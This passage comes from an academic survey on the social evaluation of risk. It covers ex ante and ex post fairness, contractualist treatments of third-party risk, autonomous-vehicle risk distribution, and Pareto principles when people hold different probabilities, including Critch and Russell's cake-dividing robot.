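Fleurbaey calls the return to a weighted sum "a quite serious challenge" and offers four replies. The most persuasive is that it may be reasonable to care whether future people could end up worse off than their ancestors. The rank-weighted criteria let future people take any risk that keeps them above their ancestors' level, which resembles familiar ideas about sustainability. This reply explains why the past could matter, but it also means that a risk could become acceptable because we learned that our ancestors were miserable.

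Another reply is that Bob's fixed level does give the planner information. If Bob has 2, the worst-off position can fall below 2 but can never rise above it, however lucky Ann is. This is true, but it matters only to someone who already cares more about the worst-off position than about Ann's prospects. Fleurbaey also thinks that ignoring the dead would cause little inconsistency in practice, since few choices affect only future generations. Finally, a planner may dislike the inequality that a risk creates and still permit it, because preventing people from doing what they want could be worse.

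### Averaging the two judgments

Another way to meet both demands is to average an ex ante score and an ex post score. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) develops a family of measures that includes the average of the expected Gini index and the Gini index of expected incomes. Its examples are Give to Ann, Coin and Shared gamble with a prize of 1, and neither score alone can distinguish all three. If we use square-root equivalents instead of the Gini index and weight the two scores equally, Give to Ann scores 1, Coin scores 1.5, and Split and Shared gamble each score 2.

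Gajdos and Maurin (2004) argue in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* that every reasonable measure must be a compromise of this kind. Their central condition is that if one prospect is at least as good as another both in every state and from each individual's point of view, it must be at least as good overall, and strictly better if any of those comparisons is strict. Together with some technical conditions, this implies that a prospect's value lies strictly between its ex ante and ex post values whenever they differ. The proof uses prospects in which each person receives a fixed share of a total that varies between states. The ex ante and ex post values of such prospects are equal, and any other prospect lies between two prospects of this type.

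The theorem doesn't specify how much weight to give the ex ante and ex post scores, and that choice can determine which policy ranks higher. In Gajdos and Maurin's example, workers in two equal sectors earn $1,000 a month without international trade. With trade, one sector still earns $1,000 and the other earns $1,500 or $600, depending on foreign demand. If the two levels of demand are equally likely and we apply the rule with weights of 2 and 1 to incomes, trade scores 1,017 ex ante and 950 ex post. Without trade, both scores are 1,000, so a planner should allow trade only if the ex ante score gets more than three quarters of the weight.

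Fleurbaey objects that a mixture "adds up the drawbacks of the two combined criteria". It can violate dominance. By the square-root standard, a certain 1.1 for each person is better than either result of the Coin toss, but the mixture scores Coin at 1.5 and the certain option at 1.1. The mixture can also violate ex ante Pareto. If Coin's prize rises to 4.2, both people expect 2.1 and prefer Coin to Split, but the mixture scores Coin at 1.58 and Split at 2.

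One could answer that a compromise between two considerations will sometimes override each of them. This is a reasonable defense of violating Pareto, which an ex post egalitarian has already given up, but a less convincing defense of violating dominance. If a fair chance makes Coin better, it should also make the result "Ann 4, Bob 0 after a fair toss" better, and the planner should count the fairness of the toss when evaluating that result.

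A planner also cannot avoid the choice by requiring the ex ante and ex post procedures to agree. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016) report in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* that only utilitarianism meets this requirement. In *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, Chew and Sagi (2012) propose a single formula instead of an average of two. The formula takes a rank-weighted measure of people's average allocations and adjusts it for the correlation between their outcomes. It can favour shared fates as well as lotteries over unfair allocations.

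### Counting chances as part of the result

*Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022), a set of slides on work in progress, lets people's expectations affect how good each outcome is. It uses amounts of a resource instead of utilities.

In one, the planner multiplies the equivalent in each state by a factor that falls as expectations become more unequal. If we use square roots throughout and treat the amounts in the table as the resource, the factor is 0.87 for Give to Ann and 1 for the other three prospects. Give to Ann then scores 0.87 and Coin scores 1, while Split and Shared gamble still score 2. The order is the same as with the half-and-half mixture, but fairness now counts as part of the result.

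In the other example, the planner assesses the result by giving more weight to people who had worse prospects. If Ann and Bob end up with the same amount but Bob's prospects were worse, the planner would take a little from Ann and give it to Bob. Bardier and colleagues describe this as compensation for worse prospects. It makes sense if a poor chance is itself a loss, as Bradley and Stefánsson's theory implies. Otherwise it is hard to see why Bob should be compensated, since he did as well as Ann. The slides acknowledge that their fairness principles are too weak to single out any simple family of rules.

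Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, already showed that this approach doesn't remove the conflict. Once results include what might have happened, dominance rules out much less, so a planner can satisfy it while favouring the coin. But if the planner must also ignore unaffected people who bear no risk, then under some further conditions the value of a prospect becomes a sum with one term for each person in each state, and each term depends only on that person's own prospect.

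Suppose the planner must also follow people's own preferences when they all share the same fate. Ann's terms, added across states, must then rise and fall with her expected utility. Because those terms don't depend on Bob, this remains true when Ann and Bob are unequal. The sum therefore depends only on people's expected utilities, which returns the planner to the ex ante view, with no concern for unequal results. Fleurbaey and colleagues conclude that a planner who dislikes inequality has to choose among three evils: "irrationality, paternalism, non-separability".

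### The 2025 impossibility

So far, the numbers for Ann and Bob have shown who is better off, and their averages have represented what each person prefers under risk. Fleurbaey acknowledges that one measure may not suit both purposes. Two people with the same income may differ in how much they dislike risk, yet a planner may see no reason to call one better off than the other.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025), in *Universal social welfare orderings and risk*, consider policies, such as climate policy, that affect people whose existence and preferences are uncertain. They find that no social ordering meets minimal requirements of fairness, social rationality and respect for people's ex ante preferences.

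*A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) gives a short proof of a closely related result that involves only one person. Suppose we don't know whether a future person, Carla, will be bold or cautious. She may receive either $50 for certain or a gamble with an even chance of $100 or nothing. Bold Carla is indifferent between them, while cautious Carla prefers the $50. Suppose also that attitudes to risk don't affect how well off someone is when there is no risk. Then $100, $50 and nothing are each as good for cautious Carla as for bold Carla. By dominance, so is the gamble. Since the gamble is as good as $50 for bold Carla, it must also be as good as $50 for cautious Carla, which contradicts her preference. The proof involves no inequality between people, so the usual egalitarian objections to ex ante Pareto don't help avoid the contradiction.

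The 2025 paper describes three responses to this conflict. The first is to drop ex ante Pareto and maximize the expected utility of an equally distributed equivalent level of well-being. Society's attitude to risk is then arbitrary, since it need not match anyone's own. Restoring part of the Pareto principle can leave only *maximin*, which ranks results by the worst-off person alone. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) derives this result for a relatively strong version of the principle, assuming that society maximizes expected utility and ignores risk attitudes when comparing riskless results.

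The second option is to give up expected utility for society. The planner replaces each person's prospect with its *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good, and applies a fair rule to those amounts. This respects everyone's attitude to risk but violates dominance. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. Carla gets $110 and Ben gets $100 if it lands heads, and Carla gets $10 and Ben gets nothing if it lands tails. Carla is cautious and finds her prospect as good as a sure $45, while Ben is bolder and finds his as good as a sure $50. The planner must judge Carla worse off, although she will have $10 more than Ben however the coin lands.

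The remaining option is to compare people by their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities even when there is no risk. An expected-utility ordering can then satisfy a version of ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey's original criterion does this, because it uses the same numbers to compare people and to calculate expectations. A planner using this approach needs to know people's attitudes to risk even to divide a fixed sum of money. Two people with $50 each could count as unequally well off because only one of them dislikes gambling, and the planner might have to move money between them.

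## Risks imposed on third parties

A *third party* is someone who bears a risk from a decision without having chosen it. For example, someone who never flies may live under a flight path and die when a plane crashes there. The criteria in the last few sections rank prospects by how good they are overall. But a person exposed to a risk for other people's benefit may also ask for a justification that she herself could accept. What counts as such a justification depends on whether she may object only to the risk or also to any resulting harm.

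*Contractualism*, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right if it can be justified to each person by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as the burden it would place on them. Most of the debate about risk uses a simple version of this test. We find the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest, without adding up different people's complaints. In Scanlon's best-known example, an accident has left a technician called Jones in severe pain under live transmission wires during a World Cup match. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon says we must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's loss would be comparable to Jones's pain.

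Jones's pain is certain, so the example doesn't show how to treat a person who only might be hurt.

### Objecting to the risk or to the harm

*Ex ante contractualists*, including Johann Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar, weigh a person's complaint by how likely that person is to be harmed. Someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying has a thousandth of the complaint of someone who is sure to die. *Ex post contractualists* consider who will actually be harmed, so if somebody is certain to die, that person's complaint counts in full, even if nobody yet knows who it is. Scanlon originally took this view, as did Sophia Reibetanz and Michael Otsuka. Scanlon later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

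*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) compares the two views using a case from Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them all one of three vaccines. Suppose full health has a utility of 10, life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Each complaint below is the utility a child loses compared with full health.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
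|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 2 | 2 |
| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy | 0.01 | 10 |
| Vaccine 3 | 1,000 children, whom we can name, die, and the rest stay healthy | 10 | 10 |

Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3 on both views. The views differ on Vaccine 2, which will kill nobody but will fail to save about 1,000 children. An ex post contractualist rejects Vaccine 2 in favour of Vaccine 1 because at least one child is virtually certain to die with it.

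Frick's defense of Vaccine 2 puts ex ante Pareto in contractualist terms by considering one child at a time. Vaccine 2 gives Ann an expected utility of 9.99 and Vaccine 1 gives her 8, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each child, or their parents, that we did what was best for that child given what we knew.

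An ex post contractualist can reply that Vaccine 2 was not actually in the interests of the children who die. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, accepts that someone could reasonably give these actual interests more weight than the children's expectations, and so finds the vaccine case persuasive but not decisive against the ex post view.

Frick's argument also doesn't extend to third parties. Every child who bears the risk of Vaccine 2 also gets the benefit, but the person under the flight path gets only the risk, so we cannot tell her that allowing the flight was in her interest. An ex ante contractualist can say only that her complaint was small because the risk was small, and that other people would have had larger complaints if nobody could fly.

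### Known and unknown victims

Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives too much importance to what we happen to know. Suppose Vaccine 3 will fail in exactly 1,000 children because of their genes. We tested everyone and identified these children, but a computer failure then erased their names. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 0.1% chance of being one of them, so the strongest ex ante complaint against Vaccine 3 falls from 10 to 0.01. The ex ante view therefore implies that losing the names makes an impermissible vaccine permissible, although the same children will die.

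Frick accepts something close to this. If a test could identify the children but would be very expensive, Frick thinks we may give the vaccine without testing. We could tell each child that the vaccine is very likely to help them, given reasonable limits on what we can spend to learn more.

Another of Rüger's examples is harder to accept. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which has thinner glass than the rest. We must let him shoot either at the thin box, which would kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which would permanently disfigure the hostages in them and lower each one's utility from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the thin box, we should save her under both versions of contractualism. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has an expected utility of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the thin box and 9.52 if he shoots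 at the others. On the ex ante view, we should therefore let him kill the person in the thin box.

The answer depends on the number of hostages. With 19 thick boxes instead of 25, each hostage's expected outcome would be 9.5 if the villain shot at the thin box and 9.525 if he shot at the others, so we should save the person in the thin box. Yet adding six people doesn't change how badly any one person gets hurt. Rüger argues that this is the kind of aggregation contractualists set out to avoid, because many small injuries now outweigh a death. Frick calls it "counting the numbers without aggregating", because the numbers matter only through their effect on each person's own chances. That description is accurate, but it doesn't make the verdict easier to justify to someone we know is in the thin box.

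Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a version of the ex ante view that avoids this result. It discounts a complaint only when the outcome is really a matter of chance, not when we merely lack information. "The person in the thin box" already refers to a particular hostage, who faces certain death and so has an undiscounted complaint. The same is true of the children with the wrong genes. But if a random device will pick the victim after we act, nobody yet faces certain death, and everyone's complaint is small. On Steuwer's view, whether we may impose a risk can therefore depend on whether a lottery has already been drawn, with the result in a sealed envelope, or is still to be drawn.

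### One known victim against many at risk

The ex ante view has a further problem when people's interests conflict from the start. In a case Frick discusses, a miner is trapped and will die unless we pay for a rescue. We could instead spend the money making the mine safer for 100 future workers, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because nobody else has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

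Many people, including Stefánsson, would also rescue the trapped miner rather than do the safety work when the expected number of deaths is the same either way. The *rule of rescue* gives priority to an identified person in great danger, so it favours the miner even if the safety work would save slightly more lives on average. Standard ex post prioritarians and egalitarians are indifferent when the expected numbers are equal, because they care about how many people die and not about how the risk was divided.

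Frick argues that ex post contractualists must choose the safety work, since they compare one death with two and, when the individual losses are equal, save the greater number. Rüger replies that they need not treat the average of two deaths as certain. If the safety work gives each of the 100 workers an independent 2% chance of being saved, it has about a 60% chance of saving at least two. An ex post contractualist could take this probability into account and still rescue the trapped miner.

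But the ex ante argument gives the same answer when more than two lives are at stake. With 1,000 future workers, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and the trapped miner would still have the strongest complaint. In a more extreme example from Francis, a lottery will pick 800 of New York's eight million people to die, and we can save either those 800 or one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, so the ex ante view seems to require saving Ted. With a large enough population, the same reasoning favors saving Ted's left hand rather than a trillion lives.

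Frick agrees that contractualism goes wrong in such cases and says we also have a separate reason to promote people's well-being, and that this reason can outweigh their complaints. Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could add this reason too. They could then also choose Vaccine 2, because leaving a million children with a paralysed leg is a greater total loss than 1,000 deaths. Francis adds that the new reason needs limits, or enough headaches would outweigh a death. If we could say when the deaths of strangers add up and headaches don't, we would already have a theory of how to weigh risks, and it's unclear what the discounted complaints would add to it.

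Francis proposes that a small risk of death should remain relevant when weighed against a certain death, because death is at stake on both sides. On this view, many such risks can together outweigh one certain death, but no number of headaches can.

### What ordinary life requires

The ex post view has the opposite problem, because it seems to forbid almost everything. Over enough flights, a plane will kill somebody on the ground. That person's complaint is that she died, and no traveller loses nearly as much by staying at home or taking a train. If we count her complaint in full, she can veto air travel. The same reasoning applies to roads, bridges and medicines. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, calls this "moral gridlock", a phrase that goes back to John Broome. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford uses the problem to defend utilitarianism, which critics often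 call too demanding, by arguing that contractualism, read this way, is at least as demanding.

Scanlon tried to avoid gridlock by requiring only adequate precautions. In his view, we must interrupt the World Cup for Jones, but we may build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though some construction workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as his. Fried argues that the only difference between the cases is that we know about Jones's injury for certain and can only predict the workers' injuries. This is a weak basis for a moral distinction, because almost no harm, even from firing a loaded gun, is certain before we act.

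Whether a harm looks certain also depends on how many acts we consider together. Suppose we give ten million people a flu vaccine that kills one person in a million. We can describe this as a one-in-a-million risk for each person or as ten expected deaths. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, suggests that the right description may depend on who is deciding. The chance of killing someone on a trip to the shops may be too small for a driver to consider, but a regulator who sets rules for thousands of trips can see the pattern and should respond to it. This explains why drivers and regulators have different duties, but it doesn't help the ex post view, because on that view the regulator would still face the full complaint of whoever dies.

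Frances Kamm uses ambulance cases to examine whether people who agree to a risk can be held to that agreement. In her example, an ambulance that speeds will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm thinks a town may allow speeding because it improves everyone's chances of survival. But she thinks the town may not commit the driver in advance to keep going when a pedestrian steps into the road, even if the five patients would die if the driver braked, because the risk is by then no longer in the pedestrian's interest. Fried objects that the person who agreed to the policy and the person in the road are the same person, so anyone who defends a theory focused on individuals needs a further reason to favor that person's interests at one time over the other. The planner faces a similar problem after the coin toss, although in the ambulance case keeping to the plan kills the pedestrian.

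Fried also argues that contractualism adds little if it retreats to the ex ante view, because when risks and benefits are spread fairly evenly and people have ordinary attitudes to risk, the rule that gives each person the best expectations is roughly the one that maximizes total welfare. James recommends the ex ante view anyway and denies that it reduces to Harsanyi's. On this view, officials may use a cost-benefit rule that is good for people in general only if nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks it imposes on them. The two views differ when risks are uneven. For example, a waste site that gives everyone in the country a small saving but exposes one village to a 10% chance of cancer might pass a cost-benefit test, but the villagers could still object.

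Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. The combined view gives people who live near the waste site a complaint even if they never fall ill. It doesn't by itself permit air travel, because the person who dies still has the largest complaint unless the burdens of living without planes can outweigh it.

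### A thousand strangers

In all of these cases, it matters how the risks to different people are connected. Suppose an action exposes each of 1,000 strangers to a 1-in-1,000 chance of the same loss, which would lower their utility from 1,000 to 0. It might do so in any of three ways:

- *One certain victim.* A lottery picks exactly one person.
- *Independent risks.* Each person faces a separate draw. There is a 37% chance of no victims, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.
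- *Shared fate.* A single draw decides for everyone, so all 1,000 suffer the loss with probability 1 in 1,000, and otherwise nobody does.

Otsuka devised two similar cases with 40 million Californians, who face either a giant roulette wheel that picks one victim or separately operated guns. Steuwer adds a cloud of gas that would kill all of them or nobody. With 1,000 people, and the square root as the priority function, the scores are:

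| Criterion | One certain victim | Independent risks | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarian (average per person) | 31.61 | 31.61 | 31.61 |
| Ex post prioritarian (average per person) | 31.59 | 31.59 | 31.59 |
| Expected equivalent, square root | 998.001 | 998.002 | 999 |
| Expected equivalent, total plus worst-off | 998.00 | 998.37 | 999 |

Each person's chances are the same in all three cases, so the two prioritarian scores don't vary. Neither formula depends on whether people suffer together.

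The equally distributed equivalent does record this. If k people suffer the loss, the square-root equivalent is

1,000 × (1 − k/1,000)²

The first victim lowers the score by 1.999, and each further victim lowers it by slightly less, because the group becomes more equal as more people share the loss. For the same expected number of victims, a risk therefore scores higher if it could harm either very few people or very many. Independent risks create little of this variation, so they score almost the same as one certain victim. The difference is larger under the rule that adds the worst-off person's utility to the total, because that utility is higher if nobody suffers, which has a 37% chance of happening.

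Ex post contractualists also have to decide whether these differences matter. They could count a complaint in full only when somebody is sure to suffer. They would then condemn the lottery with one certain victim and judge independent risks more leniently. But Steuwer points out that a trivial change can remove the certainty, as when a coin toss decides which of two people suffers, but nobody suffers if the coin lands on its edge.

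A better approach is to discount the complaint of whoever ends up worst off by the chance that anyone suffers at all. The strongest complaint is then 1,000 with one certain victim, about 632 with independent risks and 1 with a shared risk. On this approach, we might have to refuse the lottery to spare someone the loss of a leg, but we could accept the shared risk, although both produce one victim on average. If that seems wrong because a loss is equally bad for its victim whoever else suffers it, we need to treat all three cases alike. But then we must add up 1,000 tiny complaints in the case of shared risk, and it is hard to explain why we may not also add up the football viewers' disappointments and leave Jones under the wires. Steuwer thinks an ex post contractualist should accept the shared risk, and concludes that the ex post view is also biased against unidentified victims, only less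 often.

Many people would rank the three cases in the opposite order, because the shared risk could kill the whole group. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney pointed out in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes can mean concentrating risk on a few people. Suppose two people face independent risks that add up to one expected death. If each has a 50% chance of dying, there is a 25% chance that both die. If one of them bears all the risk, that chance is zero, because one person certainly dies and the other certainly lives. The chance that both die is the product of their individual risks, and for a given total this product is largest when the risks are equal. Someone who wants above all to avoid both people dying must therefore prefer the most unequal division of risk.

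The conflict depends on the risks being independent. A lottery with one certain victim gives everyone the same chance of dying and rules out a catastrophe. It does so by guaranteeing that somebody dies, which ex post contractualists object to.

Fleurbaey sides with Keeney against concentrating risk, and answers the fear of catastrophe by counting future generations as part of the population. But counting more people also weakens the case for shared risk, because the preference for suffering together is strong only when nearly everyone who counts would suffer. Suppose the strangers belong to a population of a million, and everyone else is safe at 1,000. A disaster that strikes all the strangers would leave them much worse off than everyone else. Under the square-root criterion, the advantage of a shared fate over one certain victim then falls from about 1 to about a millionth.

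### Sharing out risk on the road

A self-driving car has to distribute risk among people who never agreed to its decisions. Moving away from a cyclist may bring it closer to an oncoming car, and braking hard may endanger the driver behind. In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp describe software that makes such trade-offs explicitly. For each path the car might take, it estimates the risk to each road user as

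risk = probability of a collision × estimated harm

The planner then compares paths using five principles: minimizing overall risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally, taking responsibility into account, and setting a maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios.

The formula is ex ante because it multiplies probability by harm for each person before comparing people. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian counts the same as a 1-in-100 chance of an injury a tenth as bad. An ex post planner would also need the probability of each combination of injuries, because a list of individual risks doesn't show whether the car would hit two pedestrians together or only one of them.

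These principles can conflict. Minimizing overall risk can justify a large increase in one person's risk if it slightly reduces the risk to many others, which is the kind of aggregation contractualists reject. A maximum acceptable risk limits this by letting each person veto a risk above the maximum, however many others would benefit. Priority for the worst-off could mean priority for the person with the largest risk or for the person whom a collision would hurt most. These may be different people, since a pedestrian who would be badly hurt but is very unlikely to be hit may have a smaller risk than a passenger who is likely to be bruised.

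A planner of this kind also raises Kamm's question about the ambulance. Engineers choose the weights before anyone knows who will be in danger, and they can defend those weights by pointing to everyone's chances. But the car applies them after its sensors have detected a particular pedestrian. Although the risk to any pedestrian on one trip may be negligible, a manufacturer that installs the same weights in a million cars can expect them to determine who gets hurt in some collisions. The manufacturer is therefore in the position of James's regulator rather than a single driver.

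## When probabilities are disputed or depend on how people are described

We need probabilities to work out what someone can expect, and people may disagree about them. When they do, each may expect to gain from a plan that cannot benefit them all.

To see why Harsanyi's theorem fails when people have different probabilities, suppose that Ann gives state s the probability p(s) and Bob gives it q(s). Ex ante Pareto and expected utility theory still require society to rank prospects by a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities. An outcome that gives them utilities u and v in state s therefore contributes

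α·p(s)·u + β·q(s)·v

to the total, where α and β are fixed weights. Ann's utility counts for more, relative to Bob's, in the states she thinks likelier than he does. But a society that obeys expected utility theory must value an outcome in the same way in every state, and then multiply that value by its own probability for the state. The ratio of α·p(s) to β·q(s) must therefore be the same in every state, which is possible only if Ann and Bob have the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato describe the ways out. Society could ignore one of the two people. If Ann and Bob have the same tastes, it could average their probabilities. Weakening expected utility theory to statewise dominance doesn't remove the conflict.

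### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The trouble comes from cases in which people's disagreements about facts and about values cancel out. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a free bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people think the bridge will bring in a great many foreign goods and end the old way of life, and they would welcome that. The rest love the old way of life and think the bridge will only make it a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but each group's reason depends on a prediction that the other group thinks is false.

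Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives a planner no reason to build. A planner who defers to the people must rely on their reasons, which conflict here. The planner may still build, but only by siding with one group. The same pattern can arise when people choose a voting rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both endorse a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view.

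Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty, in which people agree about what a bridge will do but like different things about it. This is harder to accept, because ordinary trade also depends on people wanting different things. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object only to agreements based on incompatible beliefs. Unlike tastes, which cannot be wrong, incompatible beliefs mean that at least one person is mistaken.

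### Betting on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, ask what an AI system should do for owners who disagree about probabilities. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. The robot could split the cake, or it could give the whole cake to whoever was right.

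| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | If red (Alice, Bob) | If green (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Reward the right guess | 27 | 27 | 30, 0 | 0, 30 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but a robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed-weight sum of their utilities cannot carry it out. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The cake's colour does not affect these scores, so it can affect the robot's choice only if two options tie. Critch and Russell show that even then the robot cannot give both owners an expected 27.

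They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy raises one owner's expected utility without lowering the other's, using each owner's own beliefs. Their theorem is that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w and 1 − w, the robot always chooses the action that maximizes

w · P_A(observations) · E_A[u] + (1 − w) · P_B(observations) · E_B[v]

P_A(observations) is the probability Alice originally assigned to what the robot has since observed, given its actions. E_A[u] is her expected utility under her own beliefs after updating on those observations. Bob's terms are defined the same way. Priority therefore shifts towards the owner who predicted the observations better. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes their ratio to nine to one in Alice's favour. Giving her the cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20 and giving it to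 Bob scores 3. The robot carries out the bet whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

The proof uses an imaginary biased coin that puts the robot either in the world as Alice describes it, serving only her, with probability w, or in the world as Bob describes it, serving only him, with probability 1 − w. A Pareto-optimal policy would be best for a robot that never sees how the coin landed. The robot's observations change the probability that the coin picked Alice, which shifts the weights. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the observations don't change this probability, and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

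The argument for the bet is that both owners would choose it beforehand, and both would expect to do worse with a robot that insisted on splitting the cake. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) argues that this matters in practice because two nations may have to choose between sharing a powerful AI system and racing to build one each, and they are more likely to share if both expect to benefit.

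One objection to the bet is that it is sure to leave one owner with nothing. Another is that Alice and Bob could not both expect to gain from it if they shared the same belief about the colour. If both gave probability p to the cake being red, Alice would expect 30p and Bob would expect 30(1 − p). For both to expect more than 20, p would have to be above two thirds and also below one third. The bet also lowers total utility from 40 to 30 whatever the colour, so a utilitarian who compares results prefers to split the cake. A utilitarian who adds up Alice's and Bob's own expectations prefers the bet, by 54 to 40. So even utilitarians have to choose between ex ante and ex post evaluation here.

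The stakes grow if the robot keeps working. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a second cake and treat the two colours as independent. If both cakes are red, the ratio of the owners' weights becomes 81 to one. An owner who gave zero probability to something the robot sees loses all priority permanently. Critch and Russell point out that such a contract works only if the owners are still willing to uphold it after their bets are settled. The loser has an obvious reason to refuse, much like someone who loses a coin toss and asks for another.

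The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. Most people who learned that a partner was 90% sure of the opposite would wonder what the partner knew. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot go on disagreeing once each one's current probabilities are common knowledge. Alice and Bob must therefore have started with different probabilities. The bet is easiest to defend if they have talked it over, still disagree about the probabilities, and have both agreed to bet. A planner who only infers from people's beliefs that they would accept such a bet has a much weaker case for imposing it.

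### Weaker forms of unanimity

Several economists have proposed principles that respect agreement without endorsing bets like this one. Gilboa and colleagues require that everyone prefer the change and that it be a gain for everyone under some single set of beliefs, which need not be anyone's own. The cake bet fails this test. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, require instead that the change be a gain for everyone under each person's actual beliefs. The bet fails this test too, because under Alice's beliefs Bob can expect only 3.

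The bridge shows how the two tests differ. Suppose a flood of goods is worth 10 to the modernizers and −10 to the traditionalists, while a quiet bridge is worth 0 to the modernizers and 1 to the traditionalists. If everyone thought a flood had a 5% chance, both groups would expect to gain slightly, so the bridge passes the test of Gilboa and colleagues. But if the modernizers think a flood is 90% likely, then by their beliefs the traditionalists can expect to lose, and the bridge fails the other, stricter test. The stricter test seems closer to Mongin's complaint, since nobody in the story holds the 5% belief. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the test based on a single shared belief may be too narrow for people who don't have precise probabilities.

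An older proposal, by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, applies ex ante Pareto only to prospects that depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. Society then adds up people's utilities and averages their probabilities. Mongin and Pivato object that people may agree on a probability only because each of them has part of the evidence. In a version of their example, a lost key is in one of three drawers, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Ann privately learns that it isn't in the third drawer, and Bob privately learns that it isn't in the first. Each now gives the middle drawer a 4% chance, and both would gladly bet against it. But their combined evidence shows that the key must be in the middle drawer. The planner should therefore overrule Ann and Bob, even though they have the same tastes and agree on the odds.

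Other work lets each person have a range of plausible probabilities and prefer one policy to another only if it does better across the whole range. Society can then satisfy ex ante Pareto and give weight to everyone if their ranges overlap. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that if people find some probabilities more plausible than others, they must also agree on which is most plausible. Even a slight disagreement about this brings the impossibility back. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, want society to also take account of people who withhold judgment. They find that unanimity can be spurious even among people with the same range, because each can rely on a different part of it. They therefore apply their principle only where people's tastes agree.

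A planner could instead ignore people's beliefs, use its own probabilities, and respect unanimity only about final outcomes. Mongin objects that this doesn't settle where the planner's probabilities should come from. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse add that any "final" outcome becomes an uncertain prospect again once we describe it in more detail. They construct a case in which the planner's choice keeps reversing as the descriptions get more detailed.

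### One person under two descriptions

Expectations also depend on how we describe the people who have them. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Anna Mahtani argues that this leaves ex ante Pareto incompletely defined even when only one person's probabilities count. A doctor, Penelope, has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. She hears that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will be late, and she thinks Alice is equally likely to be either. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0.

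| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat whoever came first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Penelope treats whoever came first, both of her patients can expect to do better when she thinks of them by their first names, but one can expect to do worse when she thinks of the same two women by their surnames. The philosopher Gottlob Frege raised the underlying puzzle with the planet Venus, which people can see as the evening star and as the morning star without realizing that they are the same object.

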